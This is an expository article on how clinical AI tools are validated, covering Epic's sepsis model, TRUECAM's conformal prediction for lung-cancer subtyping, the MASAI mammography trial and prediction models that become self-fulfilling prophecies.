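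*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines the nine hospitals with two other studies, totalling 922,754 patients, and reports an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between sites, so a hospital could not assume that Michigan's result or Epic's own figures would apply to its patients.

### The second version

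Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It had begun work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan team published their results, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 and lets hospitals retrain it on data from their own past patients.

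Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the updated model's use over 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients, so an easier test does not fully explain the improvement. The new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests.

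False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital can't simply copy another's setting. Retraining adapts the model to local patients, but each hospital then has a different model that needs its own validation.

The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases. The alerts were also live, and because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only when clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics, an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models, which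 suggests this effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis is easy to rule out in most of those patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75.

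Dutta and colleagues also calculated the net benefit and found that the model helped only at low treatment thresholds, where false alarms matter little. The model's score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. Read as percentages, the scores differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, in a population where only 2.9 percent had sepsis. Neither version provides an uncertainty estimate for an individual patient's score.

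By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

### Do patients do better?

Some other sepsis alarms have better evidence of an effect on patients. Researchers prospectively studied one of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours than when they did not. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill or on shifts with more nurses.

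Another system, COMPOSER, uses a neural network. After two emergency departments introduced it, hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. The researchers compared the deaths with an estimate of how many would have occurred without the system, adjusting for season, patient mix and existing trends. This is a fairer comparison than the one for TREWS, but other changes at the same time could still explain part of the fall.

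Randomization deals with both problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. In the alert group, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 percent in the usual-care group.

Epic's original model also did well in a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. Emergency patients whose doctors and pharmacists could see the warning received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. According to MetroHealth, they also had more days "alive and out of hospital" on average. The hospital ended the trial early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The trial also tested the warning together with a new way of responding to it. Studies elsewhere had mixed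 results. One found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, while another found 44 percent lower odds of death after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues warn that the second study relied on billing codes and may have included more mild cases over time.

In a later test, the model performed better in MetroHealth's emergency department than it had on Michigan's wards, with an AUC of 0.77. Barey told Siwicki that the study illustrated the value of validating a model before trying it on patients. MetroHealth's experience therefore supports Coveney and Highfield on validation. It fits less well with their demand for a stated uncertainty, because the trial gave the hospital a reason to use the score even though it came without one.

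## Lung cancer subtyping with stated error rates: TRUECAM

Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score but no estimate of how far to trust it. TRUECAM is software that adds such an estimate to models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. It returns one diagnosis when the model's probabilities favor one strongly enough. Otherwise it returns every plausible diagnosis and leaves the case to a pathologist. The developers can choose in advance how often, on average, the correct diagnosis will be missing from the answer.

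*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its tests. It is a preprint of an article that Nature Biomedical Engineering published in June 2026. The error rate comes from conformal prediction, a method that makes no assumptions about the model, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). This suggests a reply to Coveney and Highfield, that perhaps nobody needs to know what a network's weights mean if a developer can limit how often its answers are wrong.

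### Two kinds of lung cancer

Most non-small cell lung cancers are either adenocarcinomas or squamous cell carcinomas, and doctors need to know which one a patient has before they choose a treatment. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles. The basic network gives each tile a probability for each cancer, and the program averages these across the tiles to get probabilities for the patient.

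Zhang and colleagues used two public collections of slides, each gathered from many US institutions. The home collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), has one slide from each of 941 patients. The outside collection, from the CPTAC program, has 1,306 slides from 416 patients. In both, patients are split about evenly between the two cancers. The team also used slides from 631 TCGA patients with cancers of the bladder, eye, uterus or adrenal gland to test what happens when someone submits the wrong kind of tissue.

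For the main test, the team trained Inception-v3, a common image network, on patients from the home collection and tested it on both collections. They compared the original network, a version with dropout, and a version with TRUECAM's changes. They also tried TRUECAM on four foundation models for pathology (UNI, CONCH, Prov-GigaPath and TITAN), but trained a separate classifier for each collection. Therefore, only the Inception-v3 results show how a trained model performs at new hospitals.

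### From probabilities to a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method in a few steps. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose slides played no part in training. These are the calibration cases. For each one, the analyst takes the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1:

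s = 1 − p(correct diagnosis).

If the network gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gave 0.20, the score is 0.80, so a higher score means a larger error.

The analyst then sorts the scores and picks a cutoff. For n calibration cases and a target error rate α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a 10 percent target error rate, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.70.

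A new patient's correct diagnosis is unknown, so the program scores each candidate as if it were correct. It returns every candidate that scores 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.30. If the network gives adenocarcinoma a probability of 0.85 and squamous cell carcinoma 0.15, the program returns only adenocarcinoma. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, it returns both, which amounts to an abstention.

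The guarantee is that

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores tie. In the example, the probability is between 90 and 91 percent.

The proof assumes only that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 past ones, meaning that every order in which the 100 patients could have arrived is equally likely. This would hold if the hospital had drawn them all at random from one population. Any of the 100 could equally well have been the new patient, so the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100 among all the scores. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 past scores are below it, so it is no higher than the 90th smallest past score and the set contains the correct diagnosis. This happens 90 times in 100.

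The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would hold even for a random number generator. Conformal prediction uses only the combined effect of the sources of error that Wu and colleagues listed, so it doesn't show which of them a developer should reduce.

### Valid but useless

A random number generator could meet the 10 percent target by returning both diagnoses for 80 percent of patients and picking one at random for the rest. Its output would include the correct diagnosis for all of the first group and half of the second, which is 90 percent coverage, but half of its single diagnoses would be wrong.

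Coverage is therefore guaranteed, but the number of patients who get a useful answer depends on the quality of the network. Two of TRUECAM's components are meant to improve the network.

One changes how the network represents images. An ordinary network can turn two very different images into nearly the same internal numbers, so a strange slide may look familiar by the time it reaches the last layer. TRUECAM limits how much each layer can stretch its input, with the aim of keeping distances between images roughly in proportion:

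L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h₁, h₂) ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are two images, h₁ and h₂ are the network's internal versions of them, and L₁ and L₂ are fixed limits. The last layer is a Gaussian process, which compares a new tile with the training tiles. It measures similarity as exp(−d²/2), which is 1 for identical tiles, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A tile far from all the training tiles therefore gets a high uncertainty. One pass through the network is enough to calculate it, whereas the dropout version needed five passes and was about five times slower.

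The other component discards tiles that don't help distinguish the two cancers. During training, every tile is labeled with the patient's diagnosis, even if it shows only healthy tissue. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters. One came mostly from adenocarcinomas and one mostly from squamous cell carcinomas, but the third, with two-thirds of all the tiles, was a mixture. Retraining without the mixed cluster raised accuracy by about 3 percent on the home patients and 8 percent on the outside ones. Removing the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy. In a limited test on two slides, a pathologist who had not seen the model's results judged sample tiles from the discarded regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

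### How often TRUECAM abstains

For the home tests, the team set aside 189 patients, used 100 to calibrate the cutoff and tested on the other 89. They repeated this with 20 separately trained networks, using 500 random splits for each, and averaged the results. The table shows the approximate share of patients in each group. Zhang and colleagues describe the results for the 99 percent target mainly by comparison with dropout, so the last two rows, which are for a version that kept all the tiles, are calculated from those comparisons.

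| Inception-v3 version | One diagnosis, correct | One diagnosis, wrong | Both diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, home | 84% | 16% | none |
| TRUECAM, 95% target, home | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| All tiles kept, 99% target, home | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| All tiles kept, 99% target, outside | 21% | 1% | 78% |

At the 95 percent target, TRUECAM cut wrong diagnoses among the 89 patients from 14 to just under 4 and left about 15 patients without a definite answer. A pathologist would have to diagnose those 15, but without TRUECAM nobody would know which of the original network's 89 answers to check.

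The 99 percent target can leave many more patients with both diagnoses. With 100 calibration patients, k is 101 × 0.99 = 99.99, which rounds up to 100, so the cutoff is the highest score. A single patient whom the network confidently misdiagnosed can therefore set the cutoff for everyone else. If the network gave that patient's correct diagnosis a probability of only 0.05, every later patient gets both diagnoses unless the network gives one of them a probability below 0.05.

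A pathologist who relies on the coverage target can also underestimate how often a single diagnosis is wrong. Coverage is measured over all patients, and a set with both diagnoses is always correct in this two-way choice, so the errors are concentrated among patients who get a single diagnosis. At the 99 percent target, 1.9 percent of the single diagnoses on home patients were wrong, nearly twice the 1 percent a pathologist might expect.

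More accurate networks need to abstain less often. The original UNI and CONCH classifiers were right for about 93 and 92 percent of home patients, and they reached the same coverage as Inception-v3 with fewer abstentions. Before any abstentions, TRUECAM's changes reduced their errors by only 10 and 8 percent. TITAN's error rate was below 5 percent to begin with, so at the 95 percent target TRUECAM returned no diagnosis for some patients. This can happen when the cutoff is below 0.5, because neither of two evenly matched diagnoses will meet it. A stricter target would avoid the problem.

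Conformal prediction had worked on prostate cancer before TRUECAM. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, trained a model on 7,788 prostate biopsies and tested it on biopsies from other men. With conformal prediction, the model made 1 error in 794 predictions about whether cancer was present, compared with 14 errors without it.

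### An average over patients

The guarantee holds on average across all patients, but not necessarily for each kind of patient. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have typical tumors and 100 have a rare form. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95 percent of the typical patients and 45 percent of the rare ones, overall coverage is (855 + 45)/1,000, or 90 percent. That meets a 90 percent target, even though the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients with the rare form.

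Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to cover hard groups too seldom and easy groups too often. They describe an alternative score, which adds up the probabilities of the diagnoses from the most likely down to the correct one. This spreads coverage more evenly but gives more answers with several diagnoses, because the basic method produces the smallest sets on average.

A hospital worried about particular groups can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, or for each diagnosis. Every group then has its own guarantee but needs its own calibration cases. A 5 percent target takes at least 19 cases per group, and a 1 percent target takes at least 99. With fewer cases, k is larger than n, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to return every diagnosis.

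TRUECAM's data are barely sufficient for setting a separate cutoff for each racial group. The home collection has 98 patients classed as "Others" by race, so a random calibration set of 100 would include only about ten of them. Zhang and colleagues instead compared results across groups without separate cutoffs. At a 90 percent coverage target, TRUECAM reduced the gap in average set size between racial groups by 42 percent on home patients and 27 percent on outside ones, compared with the original network. It also reduced the gaps in accuracy. But neither result shows that coverage was equal, since two groups can get equally small sets while one group's sets omit the correct subtype more often.

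Coverage also depends on which patients are in the calibration set, because the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets the hospital might have drawn. With 100 calibration patients and a 95 percent target, one set's true coverage typically differs from 95 percent by about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, the difference shrinks to about 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues smoothed out this variation by averaging 500 splits, but a hospital would calibrate only once, so its coverage would depend on the one set it drew.

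### When new slides are different

The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, for example when a new hospital stains its tissue differently, because new cases are no longer exchangeable with past ones.

TRUECAM reached its target coverage on the outside collection only after the team recalculated the cutoff from 100 outside patients. The result is good evidence that a hospital can restore coverage by recalibrating on its own cases, but it doesn't show that a cutoff from one hospital will work at another. Recalibration takes fairly little computation because it leaves the network's weights unchanged, but someone has to obtain 100 reliable local diagnoses first.

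Recalibrating can't restore the quality of the probabilities. At the 99 percent target, the dropout network gave a single correct diagnosis to roughly 29 percent of home patients but only 11 percent of outside ones, and the original network's results were similar. For the network with a Gaussian process, the share fell from 36 to 21 percent. The probabilities were less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones in outside patients, so the program had to abstain more often to meet the target.

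Slides of the wrong tissue are a more extreme problem. When the team mixed lung patients with an equal number who had other cancers and switched off the safeguards, coverage fell from the intended 95 percent to 47.8 percent. Most of that drop follows from the mix of patients. A prediction set that can contain only two types of lung cancer can never include the right diagnosis for a bladder tumor, so even 95 percent coverage among the lung patients would average out to about 47.5 percent overall. The experiment shows how badly the guarantee can fail if nobody checks the model's inputs, but it provides little evidence about lung slides that are only slightly unusual.

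TRUECAM tries to detect unfamiliar slides before diagnosing them. For Inception-v3, it looks for slides whose tile probabilities don't clearly favor one subtype. This measure distinguished slides of other cancers from lung slides with an AUC of 0.95. The original network's probabilities were also informative, with an AUC of 0.88. For UNI and CONCH, the Gaussian process's uncertainty worked much better than the probabilities. A developer would need examples of unfamiliar slides to find out which measure suits a given model.

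When TRUECAM's screen was strict enough to catch 99 percent of the other cancers, it also rejected 39 percent of the lung slides. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a looser screen and compensated for the slides it missed with a method called conformal risk control, which raises the cutoff until coverage reaches the target on a calibration set that includes unfamiliar cases. In the tests, coverage stayed close to 95 percent over a wide range of mixtures, but more patients got both diagnoses as the share of other cancers rose. The method still assumes that future slides will resemble the calibration mixture, so a hospital that prepared for bladder tumors would have no guarantee for a kind of slide that nobody had anticipated.

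The team applied the same screen to the outside lung patients, with the threshold set to reject 20 percent of familiar slides, and accuracy improved on the slides that remained. The team could not identify what made the two collections different, so a hospital that saw many rejections would not know whether to adjust its scanner, its staining or the model.

Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. If a new hospital has twice the share of elderly patients, for example, each elderly calibration patient counts for more when the analyst picks the cutoff. The analyst has to estimate how the two populations differ, and the calibration set effectively shrinks because a few patients carry much of the weight. The correction also assumes that the same image would lead to the same diagnosis at both hospitals.

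### What a doctor should do with two answers

Zhang and colleagues tested TRUECAM only on archived slides. They validated it on a second collection and measured its uncertainty, but no one acted on its diagnoses. They did not measure how well pathologists and the system would perform together, and they call for trials before any clinical use.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, and it isn't obvious how a pathologist should use one that contains both subtypes. With a cutoff of 0.70, a patient with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 gets the same set as one with 0.51 and 0.49. A doctor weighing the harm of each possible mistake would want to know the difference. Showing the probabilities would solve this only if they were well calibrated, and *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*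 (2024) notes that those of deep networks often aren't.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial in which members of the public identified objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some saw the model's top three answers every time. Others saw conformal sets, which had the same coverage but grew or shrank with the model's uncertainty. People with the conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks. Part of the benefit may have come from shorter lists, since the sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Sets are more informative when there are many possible answers. In a choice between two cancers, a set of two rules nothing out. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university where Zhang works, reports that TRUECAM also works on a task with 46 classes of cancer,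 where a set of two would rule out 44.

Clinicians don't always respond to an abstention as its designers intend. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. The analysis focused on predictions the researchers had selected as potentially harmful, about 89 percent of which were wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision on these conditions 62 percent of the time without AI, and 50 percent of the time when they saw the AI's predictions.

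Other clinicians saw a message in place of each harmful prediction, saying that the model was deferring to them. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left more conditions untreated than clinicians did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the condition was absent. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong one, which no real system could do.

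This result may not carry over directly to TRUECAM, because a doctor can choose not to act when the AI abstains about pneumonia, while a patient with lung cancer still needs a diagnosis. But calculations of how much abstaining helps often assume that a doctor who gets no answer will perform as they would have without the AI, and the study undermines that assumption.

Two smaller studies suggest that stating a probability helps only modestly. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an AI was right on 12 of 15 cases, and people working alone were right 53 percent of the time. With the AI's advice, they improved on every case it got right and did worse on every case it got wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles recovered from 37.5 percent of the AI's errors when they saw its probabilities, compared with 16.2 percent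 when they saw explanations written by a language model. With the probabilities, they also agreed less often with its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was not clearly higher than when they saw only the AI's answer.

More specific information about an AI's performance may help people make better decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Telling participants how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The participants did not report understanding the system any better.

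Overall accuracy, like average coverage, may not apply to the case at hand. A pathologist might learn more from knowing that the model was right on 31 of the 40 most similar past slides than from a 95 percent guarantee. But that 78 percent accuracy has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, and the slides that most need such a comparison often have the fewest similar cases on record.

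## AI in breast screening: the MASAI trial

Pathologists have not yet acted on TRUECAM's diagnoses, but radiologists in southwest Sweden used AI scores when screening about 53,000 women for breast cancer in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. The trial compared these women with a similar number whom radiologists screened without AI.

The MASAI trial tested AI as radiologists used it. A doctor weighs a model's output against other evidence and may ignore it, so the model's accuracy alone does not determine how patients fare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, argues that researchers should evaluate the clinician and the system together. A randomized trial can do this without anyone looking inside the network. If chance alone decides which women get AI-supported screening, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any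 large difference in outcomes probably comes from the AI and the way radiologists used it.

### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. But many countries are short of breast radiologists, and nearly all screening mammograms are normal.

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the women most likely to need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial network called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Roughly a tenth of examinations fall at each score, so the score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists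 read every examination without AI.

For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists saw after first looking at the unmarked images. The radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for more tests, but had instructions to recall the 1 percent with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues expected that letting radiologists see the scores as they read the images would lead to fewer false alarms when cancer was unlikely and fewer missed tumors when it was likely.

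A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the person taking the images knew which group she would join. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they chose it by rolling a die before each session.

### Outcomes chosen in advance

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. They also reveal screening mistakes. If a radiologist sees a low AI score, looks less carefully and misses a tumor, the score will seem correct until the tumor causes symptoms.

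The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. They chose that margin by weighing possible extra cancers against the work saved. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. Double reading normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if the AI group's rate was only three. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, so they continued the trial.

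### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. In the table, false alarms are recalls minus cancers found, and the numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

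| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers than those working without it, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. Among women in the safety check, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 women the AI scored 10, but in only about one of every 5,000 it scored 7 or less.

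The result for interval cancers is less certain. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, and the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.1515.

The 95 percent interval for the logarithm is therefore −0.129 ± 1.96 × 0.1515, or −0.426 to 0.168. Converting back gives ratios from 0.65 to 1.18, matching the published interval. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the target. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. A trial would need more than half a million women to have even a 50 percent chance of confirming a 12 percent reduction.

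It is also unclear how much finding the extra cancers helps women. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared during follow-up. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected during follow-up. Radiologists might have found some at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment was unnecessary. Such overdiagnosis would also inflate the AI group's sensitivity, because each harmless cancer counts as a correct detection.

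Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. AI did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which carry the greatest risk of overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers the mostly small, invasive cancers a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

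Trials of AI in colonoscopy have the same limitation. Sánchez describes one with 685 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 percent when they did not. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of colorectal cancer.

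MASAI validated the whole screening procedure more directly than a test on stored images could, and it estimated the uncertainty in the average effect. But individual women's scores came without uncertainty estimates, and Lång and colleagues do not describe verifying the software in the engineering sense. If a health service can reasonably rely on this procedure, it is a counterexample to Coveney and Highfield's "only if" claim.

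### Treatments that nobody could explain

The trial does not show why the AI gives a particular mammogram a high score. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has often managed without such explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain.

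London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes. Medical theories are much less dependable. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because more cancers and deaths occurred among those taking the supplements than among those who were not.

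London concludes that a careful test of whether something works is often better evidence than an explanation of why it should. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it may therefore harm patients. This is a good reply to the complaint that a network's weights have no meaning, but only where someone has tested the network's effect on patients.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a more general account of trust in opaque systems. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people can trust a computer simulation's result if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and compares an algorithm with a microscope.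 Scientists trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, trained people operate it, and other researchers can accept or reject what they report.

Verification and validation are still important on Durán's account, but they are only part of the evidence. Strong evidence of another kind, such as a large trial, might make up for a missing check, which a strict "only if" rule does not allow. The account is less helpful to a hospital deciding how much evidence is enough, because it does not explain how the different kinds of evidence make an algorithm reliable.

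Durán also denies that high accuracy is sufficient. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It achieved an AUC of 0.95. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial features, however well the network sorts the photographs. For instance, the network may have learned which kinds of people the police arrest.

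### Software updates and new hospitals

Unlike a drug, AI software is regularly updated by its developers, so hospitals may no longer be using the version that researchers tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. The results for interval cancers were almost the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent.

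Under MASAI's rules, the update would send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, which looks like an improvement, but another update could make the scores worse. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions against the known outcomes. This is much cheaper than repeating the trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

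The trial also took place in a limited setting. Radiologists at one Swedish hospital read all the images, which came from one model of mammography machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, so a clinic with less experienced staff might get worse results from single reading.

London could answer that drug trials have the same problem, since doctors often treat patients unlike those in the trials. But when doctors know how a drug works, they have some basis for judging whether it will work in a new group of patients. Nobody can examine a network's weights and predict how it will perform with a different mammography machine. Coveney and Highfield's concern about missing mechanisms therefore matters when a hospital wants to use results from a trial done elsewhere. More trials can partly make up for the lack of a known mechanism. ScienceBlog's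 *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, and that several Swedish and Danish screening programs already use AI.

Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on AI once they believe it is safe. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez discusses, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods without randomization, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, that would matter for MASAI's procedure, in which most mammograms are read by only one radiologist.

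### An accurate prediction that causes harm

London discusses a real case of the problem illustrated by the drug that a hospital gave only to its sickest patients. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, more of them would probably have died.

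In that case, deaths among asthma patients would at least show that the prediction had failed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that still looks accurate while it harms patients. A hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and stops treating patients with a poor prediction. These patients have fast-growing tumors, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the people who were benefiting from it.

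A hypothetical example shows why the AUC, the usual accuracy measure, does not reveal the harm. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. When a model makes only two distinct predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors, and specificity is the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing tumors.

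When everyone gets radiotherapy, 120 patients survive and 80 die, so

AUC = ½ (70/120 + 50/80) ≈ 0.60.

Once the hospital follows the model, 100 survive and 100 die, so

AUC = ½ (70/100 + 70/100) = 0.70.

The model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting with two types of patient. If the treatment harms neither type and doctors reserve it for those with the better prediction, the AUC cannot fall.

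Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the change, because the model predicts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30 percent now survive. But if the hospital then retrained the model on recent patients, the prediction would drop to 30 percent. The model would be well calibrated and better at ranking patients, but the harmful policy would continue.

A useful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose a model sorts 200 people into a high-risk group and a low-risk group of 100 each. Without treatment, 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have a heart attack. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves the risk, they prevent 20 heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model, even though the AUC fell because the treatment worked.

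Doctors have faced the same problem with patients in a coma. If they predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies, which seems to confirm the prediction even if the patient would have recovered. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects medical knowledge. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a rule that denies patients a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body if a model puts their chance of survival below 10 percent. If the machine improves enough to save these patients, doctors may not find out, because the patients no longer receive it.

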